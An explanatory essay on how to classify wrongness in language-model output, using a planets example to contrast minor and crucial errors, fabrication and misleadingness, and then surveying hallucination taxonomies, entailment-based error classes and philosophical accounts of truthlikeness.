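# Degrees of wrongness in generated text: minor error, crucial error, fabrication and misleadingness

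## What it means for a generated passage to be wrong

Language models write fluent text, but some of it does not match reality. Researchers usually call these failures hallucinations. The word covers a wrong date in an otherwise accurate biography, a wrong answer to the user's question, a court case that never took place and, under some definitions, a correct statement that does not appear in the document the model was summarising. These failures differ in kind and, most people would say, in how bad they are.

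To illustrate the differences, suppose someone asks a model how many planets the Solar System has. A correct answer would be that there are eight, with Venus second from the Sun and Earth third.

Suppose a reader asks how many planets the solar system has, and the passage correctly answers eight but lists Earth second from the Sun and Venus third. The swap is a minor error, a false claim that does not change what the reader needed from the passage. If the passage answers nine instead, it contains a crucial error, a false or missing claim on the point that the reader needed. If it answers eight but credits the number to a report that does not exist, the citation is a fabrication, content produced with no basis in any source. A passage is misleading if it tends to leave a reader with a false belief, whether or not any of its sentences is false. For example, if the whole reply is that schoolchildren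 learned for decades that there were nine planets, the reply is true, but a reader who knows no better will come away believing that there are nine.

The count of eight planets dates from 24 August 2006, when the International Astronomical Union, which names celestial bodies, voted to reclassify Pluto as a dwarf planet. Pluto had been the ninth planet since its discovery in 1930. *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t* (Pearson, 2026) reports that NASA's administrator wants it to be a planet again, and the planetary astronomer Paul Byrne says in *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status* (Cooper, 2026) that the other dwarf planets are planets too. According to Pearson, a definition that broad could add more than a hundred planets, including the Moon, so the dispute gives little support to a count of nine. It does show that whether a passage is judged wrong depends on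 what the checker compares it with, and that a vote can change the judgment.

The four labels describe different things. Minor and crucial errors differ in how much the point matters to the person who asked, not in how far the claim is from the facts. If someone asks how many planets orbit the Sun, answering nine instead of eight ruins the answer, while also placing Earth one position off in the order barely affects it, even though both errors are off by one. Whether one falsehood can be closer to the truth than another is an old problem in philosophy, known as truthlikeness. Fabrication concerns where the content came from, so a figure that a model invents is still fabricated if it happens to be right. Misleadingness concerns what the reader ends up believing.

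So several labels can apply to the same passage. "Nine", credited to a report that does not exist, is a crucial error, a fabrication and misleading. The remark about schoolchildren contains no false sentence, but it is misleading, and leaving out the current count is a crucial error.

Minor and crucial errors differ in severity, but fabrication and misleadingness have no fixed place on that scale. The invented report does little harm to a child who only wants the number, but a journalist who has to cite a source for the number needs exactly the part that the model made up. Whether an error is minor or crucial also depends on the question. The swap is minor here, but if the user had asked which planet is third from the Sun, "Venus" would have been a crucial error.

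### Passages, claims and references

A passage is the text being judged, here the model's whole reply. A claim is the smallest part of a passage that someone can check as true or false by itself. The correct answer contains three claims: the count, the place of Venus and the place of Earth. The reference is what the checker compares the claims with, either a given source text or the facts of the world.

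How the checker splits the passage into claims affects the result. Two of the three claims are false in the swapped answer, compared with only one in the answer "nine". Scoring by the share of false claims would therefore rank the swapped answer as worse, even though it is the harmless one. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compare benchmarks (standard test sets) for hallucination detectors and warn that claim-level scores are not interchangeable when they come from different ways of splitting. Other benchmarks mark the faulty words or give the whole response a single verdict. A single verdict doesn't show where the error is or how much of the response it affects.

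### True to a source, or true of the world

Faithfulness is agreement with a given source, while factual accuracy, or factuality, is agreement with the world. A passage can have either one without the other. If a model summarizes the chapter on planets in a 1990 school textbook, a summary that lists nine planets is faithful but false, while one that lists eight is true but unfaithful. Under the definition in *FaithBench* (2024), a test of machine-written summaries, the sentence "water is odorless" is a hallucination if the source passage states that water has a smell, even though the sentence is true.

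In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) examined how often unsupported content turns out to be true in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Their annotators marked every span of words that the article did not support, and found such spans in more than 70% of the summaries. When a summary added something from outside the article, the addition was wrong over 90% of the time. In one exception, a system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year. The same sentence also named a Conservative MP, Zac Goldwin, who does not exist. Maynez and colleagues favoured tolerating additions that are true and improve the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this.

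Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that evaluators should make their choice of reference explicit. They ask evaluators to specify a "reference world model", which determines what is true for the task, the part of it available to the model, and a policy for conflicts between sources. In their example, a model is given a source text in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and it answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address. A researcher on summarisation might call the answer a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on general question answering might call it correct. For the old textbook, the conflict policy would determine whether the book or present-day astronomy takes precedence.

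*HalluLens* (2025) defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data. Under this definition, a model trained only on books from before 2006 could say that the solar system has nine planets and be factually wrong without hallucinating.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) turns the two standards into rules that return 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. Let R be the stored reference answer and c any claim in the model's answer.

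- Faithfulness rule: return 1 if there is some c that R does not support.
- Factual-correctness rule: return 1 if there is some c that R contradicts, or some specific, checkable c that is untrue.

Question-answering benchmarks often store only a few words as the reference. With "eight" as R, the rules give these results for the planets example:

| Answer | Faithfulness rule | Factual-correctness rule |
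| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight; Venus second, Earth third | 1 | 0 |
| Eight; Earth second, Venus third | 1 | 1 |
| Nine; Venus second, Earth third | 1 | 1 |
| Eight, credited to a report that does not exist | 1 | 1 |
| Schoolchildren learned for decades that there were nine | 1 | 0 |

Under the faithfulness rule every answer fails, even the correct one, because the word "eight" supports nothing about Venus. The factual-correctness rule accepts the correct answer, but it also accepts the remark about schoolchildren. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) suggests holding a text to the courtroom oath of "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". The remark about schoolchildren fails only on "the whole truth", which neither rule tests. Neither rule distinguishes the swapped planets from the wrong count, either.

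In practice, judging faithfulness and judging factual correctness can give very different results. Valjakka and colleagues had a human annotator label 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness, then had seven language models judge the same answers. With instructions based on faithfulness, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers from one of the small models, Mistral-7B, while the annotator had flagged 153. With instructions based on factual correctness, GPT-5.4 flagged 176. Claude Opus 4.7's results hardly changed between the two sets of instructions, so the size of the effect depends on the judge. In a bad case, though, a published hallucination rate could depend more on the wording of the judge's instructions than on the answers. In the summaries of 2020, unsupported additions were nearly always false, so a checker could treat "unsupported" and "false" as the same with little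 error. Those summaries were a different task and came from much older systems, but it no longer seems safe to treat the two as the same.

### How "hallucination" came to cover all of this

According to *AI Hallucinations* (2024), computer vision researchers around 2000 associated the word "hallucination" with useful invention, such as adding plausible detail to a blurred image or filling in a missing part. Later it became a name for errors. In machine translation it meant output that read well but had nothing to do with the source sentence, and *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) still placed it at the extreme end of possible errors. None of the faulty answers about planets would clearly have counted as hallucinations in this sense, since they are all at least on topic.

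Work on summarisation widened the term "hallucination" to cover any content that the source does not support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gave what became a standard definition, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". It defended the metaphor on the grounds that hallucinated text seems to have a basis, much as a psychological hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, "source" came to include world knowledge, as Liu and colleagues recount. A recent survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), defines the term as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". This definition combines two standards, and the planets table shows that the same answer can meet one and fail the other.

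Researchers still don't agree on what "hallucination" means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers from five major conferences with the word in their titles. It meant any factual error in 40% of them, a confident or plausible-sounding error in 35%, output unfaithful to a source in 21%, and output that contradicts itself in 4%. Kim and colleagues want to reserve the term for confident errors, because "I'm not sure, but maybe nine" gives the reader a reason to check and a flat "nine" does not. Of 24 authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty are different, and four had distinguished them in their own work. The proposal has considerable merit because it brings the reader's position into the definition, but it would not distinguish a confident swap of Venus and Earth from a confident "nine".

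### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that their labels, one yes or no per answer, cannot capture severity or partial correctness. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, object that even the finer classifications are based on how a text compares with a reference and leave out how it comes across to the reader. They had 193 people rate chatbot output in sessions designed to provoke errors. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for whether sources could be verified and 0.09 for whether the presentation was free of deception. These ratings are impressions, since nobody checked the answers, and people who rated one dimension low tended to rate the others low too. But participants were least satisfied with framing and sourcing, which a label of "correct" or "incorrect" does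 not cover.

One advantage of the crude label is that people can agree on it. When a second annotator labelled 300 of the answers in the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the two annotators reached a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreeing on types is harder. The hallucination detector in *HIVE* (2026) assigns each answer one type from a fixed list that includes factual error, fabrication, unsupported and incomplete, and humans agreed less on the types than on correctness. This may be partly because each answer must get exactly one type. "Nine", backed by an invented report, is both a factual error and a fabrication, so two careful annotators could choose different types while agreeing about everything in the text.

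Anyone who wants more than a yes-or-no verdict therefore has to work out what kinds of failure there are, and whether different people would classify the same failures in the same way. They also have to show that wrongness comes in degrees, so that "nine" is worse than the swap by some standard other than one reader's annoyance. Finally, they have to work out how many errors like the swap, if any, a text may contain before people should stop relying on it.

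## Sorting errors by what follows from what

Van Deemter classifies errors by whether the generated text follows logically from the information it was meant to express, and whether that information follows from the text. This sorts errors without relying on anyone's taste. The classification is designed for data-to-text generation, in which a program turns structured data, such as temperature readings, into sentences.

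### Three schemes and one restaurant

Van Deemter starts from three earlier schemes. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, require a generated text to state all of the input facts and nothing else. A text that leaves out a fact has an omission, and one that adds something has a hallucination. They check for both with a natural language inference model, a program that takes two pieces of text and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They find omissions by testing whether each input fact follows from the generated text, and hallucinations by testing whether the text follows from all the facts together. In their example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is by the river, and the text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."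 The text gets both labels because it doesn't imply that Blue Spice is a pub and the facts don't imply that children are welcome.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. This is probably the best-known distinction in the field, but it doesn't cover omissions.

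Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, sort errors by the words at fault. Their annotators read computer-written basketball reports and marked each mistake as a wrong number, a wrong name, some other wrong word, a context error, a statement that nobody could reasonably check, or "other". A context error is a phrase that leads to a wrong inference because of the surrounding text. For example, one report follows a Grizzlies player's score with the statement that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points", which implies that the two were teammates, although they were opponents. In 21 reports averaging 289 words, the annotators found 418 errors, including 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 other wrong words.

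To compare the schemes, van Deemter takes an input with three facts: x is a restaurant, its food is Italian and its prices are low. "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" would be a correct output. Van Deemter labels four faulty outputs as follows.

| Output | Omission and hallucination | Intrinsic and extrinsic | By faulty word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x is an Italian restaurant | Omission | No label | No label |
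| x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant | Hallucination | Extrinsic | Wrong word |
| x is a veggie restaurant | Both | Extrinsic | Wrong word |
| x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant | Both | Intrinsic | No label |

Dušek and Kasner give the same labels to "veggie" and "affordable Norwegian" as descriptions of a cheap Italian restaurant. A vegetarian restaurant could still be cheap and Italian, while "Norwegian" gets the cuisine wrong. The intrinsic and extrinsic labels separate these two errors, but they don't show that "x is a veggie restaurant" leaves out the price and the cuisine.

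The last column is the least reliable. Van Deemter concedes that "Norwegian" might count as a wrong name and "veggie" as uncheckable. It's hard to see why "Norwegian" should get no label, since Thomson and Reiter's definition of a wrong word covers any incorrect word that is not a number or a name. Their annotators also compare the text with the real world, not with the input, so if the restaurant happens to be vegetarian, they would not count "veggie" as an error, even if the program had no way of knowing.

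Labelling by word is also difficult because the same mistake can be marked in more than one way. Suppose Lou Williams scored 14 points and had 1 rebound, Solomon Hill scored 30 and had 6, and a report says Williams had 30 points and 6 rebounds. Either both numbers are wrong or the name is. Thomson and Reiter sensibly tell annotators to choose the reading with the fewest mistakes, but the error count then depends partly on that convention.

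### Deriving the classes

In this section, I is the input, O is the output, and I ⊨ O means that O follows from I, that is, O is true in every possible situation in which I is true. We assume for now that neither contradicts itself. Checking whether I ⊨ O and whether O ⊨ I gives four possible results.

If I ⊨ O and O ⊨ I both hold, the text and the input match. If only I ⊨ O holds, the text is too weak, because everything in it is right but some of the input is missing. If only O ⊨ I holds, the text is too strong, because it contains the whole input and something more. If neither holds, the text both omits something and adds something.

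When neither the input nor the output follows from the other, it also matters whether both could be true. A cheap Italian restaurant could be a veggie restaurant, so "x is a veggie restaurant" is logically independent of the input. "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" contradicts the input, at least if a restaurant has only one cuisine. In symbols, I ⊨ ¬O, meaning that the output must be false if the input is true. This question doesn't arise for texts that are too weak or too strong, given the assumption that neither the input nor the output contradicts itself. If the output is too weak, it follows from the input, so an input that also ruled it out would contradict itself. If the output is too strong, it implies the input, so it would contradict itself if the input ruled it out.

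Van Deemter then drops the assumption that the output is consistent and also considers outputs with no content. A tautology, which is true whatever the facts are, follows from any input, so it counts as too weak. A self-contradictory text counts as too strong, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including the input.

| Class | Condition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
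| 0. Matched | I ⊨ O and O ⊨ I | x is an affordable Italian restaurant |
| 1a. Too weak | I ⊨ O but O ⊭ I; O is not a tautology | x is an Italian restaurant |
| 1b. Tautologous | I ⊨ O but O ⊭ I; O is a tautology | x is Italian or not |
| 2a. Too strong | O ⊨ I but I ⊭ O; O is consistent | x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant |
| 2b. Self-contradictory | O ⊨ I but I ⊭ O; O is inconsistent | x is a veggie steak restaurant |
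| 3a. Independent | I ⊭ O, O ⊭ I and I ⊭ ¬O | x is a veggie restaurant |
| 3b. Contradictory | I ⊭ O, O ⊭ I and I ⊨ ¬O | x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant |

Temperatures illustrate the classes well, because each statement covers a range. Suppose the input is "above 22°C". "Above 21°C" covers the input's whole range and more, so it is too weak. "Above 23°C" covers only part of that range, so it is too strong. "Below 25°C" overlaps with the input, but neither range contains the other, so the two statements are independent. "Below 22°C" has no overlap with the input, so it contradicts it.

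The four faulty restaurant descriptions now fall into four different classes. The older label "intrinsic hallucination" covers the contradictory outputs, while "extrinsic hallucination" combines two classes, outputs that are too strong and outputs that are independent.

### When does something follow?

Sorting errors this way depends on telling whether one statement follows from another, which is easy with temperatures but often hard with ordinary language. Van Deemter gives the example of inferring "It's a warm day" from an input that says it is above 22°C. "Warm" is vague, and automatic inference may not be able to handle such vagueness. Metaphor is also a problem. If a forecast for a sunny day mentions "wall-to-wall sunshine", a checker who reads it literally will count it as a hallucination, because the input doesn't mention any walls. Van Deemter therefore wants checkers to interpret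 each sentence as a reader would, in context and including what it implies.

In the Blue Spice example, the inference model misclassified the sentence about children. It gave a probability of 0.72 that the sentence contradicted the facts, and only 0.17 that it neither followed from them nor contradicted them. But some pubs admit children, so the sentence is independent of the facts. The mistake did not affect Dušek and Kasner's method, which checks only whether "follows" is the most likely of the three answers. A version that separated independent from contradictory outputs would have got this example wrong. Newer models would probably do better, but it is natural to mistake something unlikely for something impossible.

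The opposite mistake is to treat a very likely statement as though it followed from the input. Thomson and Reiter point out that a Memphis Grizzlies home game is nearly always in Memphis, but that this doesn't follow from data containing only "home", because the league plays a few games abroad. Van Deemter met the same problem in a pilot study in which experts applied the classes to commercial advertisements. Some advertisements contained remarks like "This place has an amazing atmosphere", which did not follow from the input. Van Deemter and colleagues encouraged the annotators to accept these remarks because a dissatisfied customer would struggle to prove them false in court. Van Deemter admits that this replaces the question of whether the text follows from the input with whether it is true or likely to be true.

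### Questions that come without an input

The full set of classes applies only if the task is to express everything in the input. A summary should follow from the document, but the whole document shouldn't follow from the summary, because a summary is meant to leave things out. Nearly every good summary is therefore "too weak", and somebody has to decide which omissions matter.

Most people who ask a chatbot a question don't supply a document. One could treat the model's training data as the input instead, but that data contains contradictions. For example, old textbooks list nine planets and newer ones list eight. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so every answer would follow from the training data and none would count as a hallucination. Van Deemter notes that this approach would need a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything, and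 that this would considerably complicate the idea of "following from".

Without an input, a checker can still test whether an answer is tautologous or contradicts itself. Van Deemter replaces I ⊨ O (the input entails the output) with the question of whether the answer is true, and O ⊨ I (the output entails the input) with the question of whether it is informative enough for its purpose. He doubts that anyone could settle either question objectively for, say, a political essay. He suggests a logic of beliefs for cases in which a true statement or an omission misleads the listener.

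Liu and colleagues propose naming a reference for every evaluation, which fills part of this gap. Under their formal definition, each claim is true, false or unknown relative to the chosen reference, and an answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. For example, a model's answer that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature contradicts the prize records, which list Jon Fosse, even though the user supplied no text. In another of their examples, a model describes Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. It names a capital, which is false because the country has none according to the retrieved document, and it gives a population of two million, which is unknown.

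This brings back the contradictory class for open questions, but not the others. An unknown claim is not a hallucination under the definition, even though the term "extrinsic hallucination" was meant to cover cases like the population of Freedonia. An answer that leaves out something essential isn't a hallucination either. Choosing a reference also takes work, because no complete record of the world exists. Liu and colleagues expect evaluators to use something bounded, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines.

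### How far other taxonomies agree

Huidrom and Belz (2022) surveyed schemes for annotating errors in generated text and found little agreement on how many types there should be or how fine the distinctions should be. Even a simple division into omissions, additions and substitutions doesn't exactly match van Deemter's classes.

Omission, addition and substitution describe how someone would have to change the correct text to produce the faulty one. Omission corresponds to outputs that are too weak, and addition to outputs that are too strong. Substitution can correspond to more than one class. Replacing "Italian" with "Norwegian" produces a contradiction, but replacing "affordable Italian" with "veggie" produces an independent statement. An annotator could equally well record the second replacement as two omissions and an addition. Researchers who settle on one taxonomy can still use it to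 compare systems. *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems* (Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi, 2024) does this for content errors in the output of 15 systems, from rule-based programs to large language models.

Belikova and Rykov find partial overlaps among the benchmarks for hallucination detectors. Several label conflicts with the evidence, and several label unsupported additions, using names such as "contradictory", "baseless", "out-of-article" and "invented". But the correspondences are "many-to-many rather than exact equivalences", because a label's meaning depends on the task, the evidence and the annotation rules.

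The meanings of shared terms have also changed. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) counts a summary that gives someone's birth year first as 1980 and then as 1975 as an intrinsic hallucination, so the term now covers texts that contradict themselves as well as texts that contradict the source. Cossio defines extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with the model's training data. A true addition to a summary is extrinsic under the original definition, but might not be under this one. Two studies could therefore report different rates of "extrinsic hallucination" for the same summaries solely because they define the term differently.

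Recent taxonomies tend to be longer. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, distinguish eleven categories. Seven concern the instructions, the input or the text itself:

- doing the wrong task
- ignoring a requirement, such as length
- contradicting the input
- adding baseless information
- omitting information
- contradicting oneself
- incoherent structure

The other four concern facts about the world: factual recall errors, factual inference errors, fabricated entities and fictional claims about real ones.

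Several of these are van Deemter's classes under other names. In one of their examples, a model has to correct the spelling of a sentence about a dog that barked loudly at its foe. Returning only "The dog barked loudly" is an omission, which makes the text too weak. Adding that the foe was a squirrel on a branch is baseless information, which makes the text too strong. But the wrong task, the ignored requirement and the incoherent structure do not fit a logical scheme, since a text can answer the wrong request without saying anything false.

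More categories also mean more borderline cases. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors of a specified type into correct texts, filtered the results automatically, and then had two annotators check each test item against the definition of its type. The annotators agreed 80.56% of the time, and only about two thirds of the items passed without editing. The annotators had written the taxonomy themselves and only had to confirm or reject a proposed label, so people choosing freely among eleven labels would probably agree less.

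*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers, sorts errors into five broad types and 22 narrower ones. One answer can have several types of error, such as a wrong name and an invented source. Factual contradictions make up 58.9% of the marked errors overall and 92.6% of those in science. The answers all come from one fairly small model, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. If they are typical, a scheme with only the broad types would put nearly all errors in science answers into the same category.

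### Testing the classes on the planets

The planets question is one of these science questions. It has no input, so the three claims in the correct answer serve as the reference.

| Answer | Class |
| --- | --- |
| Eight; Venus second, Earth third | Matched |
| Eight | Too weak |
| Venus second, Earth third | Too weak |
| Eight; Earth second, Venus third | Contradictory |
| Nine; Venus second, Earth third | Contradictory |
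| Schoolchildren learned for decades that there were nine | Independent |

"Nine" and the swap of Venus and Earth fall into the same class, although only "nine" is a crucial error. "Ninety" would also be in that class, as would an answer that got all three facts wrong. A plain "eight" and the answer that gives only the positions of Venus and Earth both count as too weak because they omit facts, although "eight" is all that the user wanted and the other answer doesn't address the question.

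The classes show that information is missing or added, but Van Deemter acknowledges that they don't show how much, or what the text is about. "x is a Norwegian restaurant" is in the same class as "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant", although it also leaves out the price. "The cat is on the mat" and "x is a veggie restaurant" are both independent of the facts about the restaurant. So is the remark about schoolchildren, although it is on topic and likely to mislead.

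Xu and colleagues' categories separate "nine" from the swap by the number of facts involved, not by the effect on the reader. "Nine" is a factual recall error because it gets a single fact wrong, while the swap is a factual inference error because it mixes up two facts. Neither type counts as worse than the other. The distinction is also hard to apply automatically. The detector that Xu and colleagues trained confused the two types and often missed both. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of errors it finds with the share of its reports that are correct, were about 36 out of 100 for recall errors and 27 for inference errors, compared with 90 for incoherent structure.

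Van Deemter's classes can separate the two answers if the reference is smaller. The user asked only for the number of planets, so the reference could be just the fact that there are eight. "Nine" still contradicts it. The swapped answer now implies the reference and adds something about Venus and Earth, so it is only too strong. But the correct answer also adds something about Venus and Earth, so it is too strong as well, and a checker would need a separate test to find out which addition is true.

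The smaller reference works, to the extent that it does, because someone decided beforehand which fact the user needed, and the logic cannot determine that. Van Deemter therefore calls the scheme the topic-independent part of a full analysis. For a system that advises doctors on treatment, someone with medical knowledge would have to add further distinctions to judge whether an error is medically significant.

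## Whether one falsehood can be further from the truth than another

Van Deemter's classes don't separate "nine planets" from "nine billion planets", but most people would say that "nine planets" is closer to the truth. Philosophers have been trying to define this closeness, which they call truthlikeness or verisimilitude, since the early 1960s.

### True or false, with nothing in between

According to the principle of bivalence, every claim is either true or false. Two wrong answers, such as "nine" and "nine billion", are then equally false. In *Replies*, the philosopher Catherine Elgin (2020) accepts bivalence for practical reasons and counts even approximate truths as strictly false. Two true claims joined by "and" make another true claim, and a valid argument from true premises has a true conclusion. A true sentence also stays true when someone repeats it elsewhere, provided it includes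 its time and place. Looser kinds of truth lack these guarantees. A physicist might describe an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid for one purpose and as having a rigid shell for another, but joining the two descriptions gives nothing useful.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) begins its case for degrees of closeness to the truth with the number of planets. There are eight, so the false answer "nine" is closer to the truth than "nine billion". Truths seem to differ as well, since "between seven and nine" is closer to the whole truth than "zero or more". A falsehood may even be closer to the truth than a true statement is. The statement that the number is either less than nine or greater than nine is true, but it rules out only one number, and the false answer "nine" is arguably the better approximation.

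Much of the interest in these comparisons comes from the history of science. Physicists once thought atoms were fundamental, and later thought they were made of fundamental protons, neutrons and electrons. Both views were false, because protons and neutrons have parts of their own, but the change looks like progress. If every falsehood is equally far from the truth, it's hard to say what that progress was.

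Accepting degrees of closeness to the truth doesn't require giving up bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Someone can hold that the answers "nine" and "nine billion" are both false and still think that one is further from the truth than the other. Whether anyone can define that distance is still disputed.

### Probability, vagueness and the word "true"

A claim's probability is how likely it is to be true given the evidence, whereas its truthlikeness is how close it comes to the whole truth. "There are zero or more planets" is certain but nearly worthless. "There are seven planets" has a probability of zero, because astronomers know that there are eight, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* it can be closer to the truth than some claims that people know to be true. Scores for confidence do not reflect this difference.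 The Brier score, for instance, adds up the squared gaps between the probability someone gives each answer and that answer's truth value, 1 or 0. If the possible answers are single numbers with equal weights, someone certain that there are nine planets gets the same penalty as someone certain that there are nine billion.

Closeness to the truth is also different from vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* gives the example of Alan, who is exactly 179 cm tall. "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" is precise, clearly false and very close to the truth. "Alan is tall" is vague, and at 179 cm it's neither clearly true nor clearly false. In a fuzzy logic, which allows truth values between 0 and 1, "Alan is tall" might have a fairly high value and the claim about 178 cm a value of 0, even though the claim about 178 cm is the better guide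 to Alan's height.

Philosophers disagree about whether vague sentences have such intermediate values. Nicholas Smith argues that no theory of vagueness can be correct without them. A common objection is that they make contradictions partly true. In standard fuzzy logic, if "Alan is tall" is half true, so is "Alan is tall and Alan is not tall". Brian Weatherson's *True, Truer, Truest* argues that some sentences are truer than others, without putting them on a numerical scale. None of this helps with "there are nine planets", which is not a borderline case. *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, an essay on an internet forum, treats vagueness and approximation as two reasons for adopting the same fuzzy truth values, but the example of Alan's height shows that a claim can be close to true in one sense and far from it in the other.

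Paul Égré argues that the word "true" is gradable, like "full". People talk about half-truths much as they talk about half-full glasses, and "true" can mean either perfectly true or true to some extent. He may well be right about how people use the word, but that doesn't give us a way to work out which of two false answers is closer to the truth.

### Popper's definition

The philosopher of science Karl Popper proposed the first precise definition of closeness to the truth. It relies on a theory's consequences, meaning everything that follows from the theory. A single claim can count as a theory. For example, "There are nine planets" has the true consequence that there are fewer than a hundred planets and the false consequence that there are more than eight.

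According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper counted theory A as at least as close to the truth as theory B if all the true consequences of B are also consequences of A, and all the false consequences of A are also consequences of B. If T(A) stands for the true consequences of A and F(A) for the false ones, the conditions are:

T(A) ⊇ T(B) and F(A) ⊆ F(B)

A is strictly closer if it also has a true consequence that B lacks, or lacks a false consequence that B has.

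This works well for comparing true theories, since it ranks the more informative one higher whenever one implies the other. But it never ranks a false theory as closer to the truth than any other theory. Pavel Tichý and David Miller proved this independently in 1974. According to the notes to Oddie (1986), in *Popper on Truthlikeness*, Carl Hempel had proved a slightly more restricted version in 1970 but never published it.

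This version of the proof follows Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*. Suppose A is false, and let f be one of its false consequences. There are only two ways A could be strictly closer to the truth than B, and neither is possible.

Suppose that A has a true consequence, a, that B lacks.

1. A implies both a and f, so it implies "a and f".
2. "a and f" is false, because f is false.
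3. B does not imply "a and f", because it would then imply a.
4. A therefore has a false consequence that B lacks, which breaks the second condition.

Now suppose that B has a false consequence, g, that A lacks.

1. "If f, then g" is true, because classical logic counts a conditional as true whenever its "if" part is false.
2. B implies "if f, then g", because B implies g.
3. A does not imply it. A implies f, so A would then imply g as well.
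4. B therefore has a true consequence that A lacks, which breaks the first condition.

The planet answers "nine" and "nine billion" show this. "Nine" correctly implies that there are fewer than a hundred planets, which "nine billion" does not. But "nine" also implies "there are fewer than a hundred planets, and there are exactly nine", which is false and does not follow from "nine billion". "Nine billion" wrongly implies that there are more than a hundred planets, but this gives it a true implication that "nine" lacks, "if there are nine planets, there are more than a hundred", which is technically true because there are not nine. Every advantage that "nine" has over "nine billion" comes with an artificial disadvantage of this kind, so the definition can't rank them.

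Popper responded that nobody needed a precise definition, a response Mapping Ignorance calls disappointing. Johansson (2016), in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, is more sympathetic to an informal notion and argues that people need one to make sense of the history of science, even if they can't measure it. That seems reasonable for nine and nine billion, where nobody disagrees about which is further from the truth, but it's less helpful when people disagree about which of two errors is bigger.

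### Content, consequences and likeness

Later definitions fall into three main groups. Content approaches look only at how much a claim says and whether it's true. Popper was tempted by a version that ignores the false consequences and compares only the true ones. The child's play objection is that this makes it too easy to improve a false theory. "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" has every true consequence that "there are nine planets" has, plus some new ones, such as "either there are not nine planets or they are all made of green cheese", so it counts as closer to the truth.

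Some content approaches don't reward adding an arbitrary falsehood, such as "the moon is made of cheese", to a false theory, but the basic idea has a deeper problem. "Ten planets" and "ten billion planets" are both false, and they say about equally much because each names one exact number. An approach that considers only whether a claim is true and how much it says has to give them the same score.

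Consequence approaches keep Popper's idea of weighing true consequences against false ones but count only the relevant ones. Tichý's weather example shows why. Suppose the weather can only be hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, which gives eight possible kinds of weather, and that it is in fact hot, rainy and windy. If we treat logically equivalent sentences as one, every complete description of the weather has 128 consequences, and a false complete description always has 64 true consequences and 64 false ones. "Cold, rainy, windy" therefore has the same tally as "cold, dry, still".

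These tallies are also a problem for the philosopher James Joyce's attempt to explain away the intuition that some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others. Joyce agreed that Kepler's beliefs about the planets were more accurate than Copernicus's, but attributed this to the other true beliefs that Kepler's theory supports, such as the belief that the Earth's distance from the Sun varies with the seasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this explanation because counting everything that follows from each theory doesn't favour Kepler. Joyce would therefore need a reason to count some consequences and ignore others.

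One simple approach counts only the basic features. *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (Cevolani and Festa, 2018) describes a measure that subtracts the share of features a claim gets wrong from the share it gets right. If the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy, "cold, rainy, windy" scores 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, while "cold, dry, still" scores −1. But the measure can't handle claims that don't commit to any single feature. "Hot or rainy" is true and "cold or dry or still" is false, yet both score 0, the same as saying nothing. Cevolani and Festa fix this by giving partial credit to claims that make a true feature more likely. Their revised measure is equivalent to one that Tichý and Graham Oddie had already reached by asking how much one possible state of the world resembles another.

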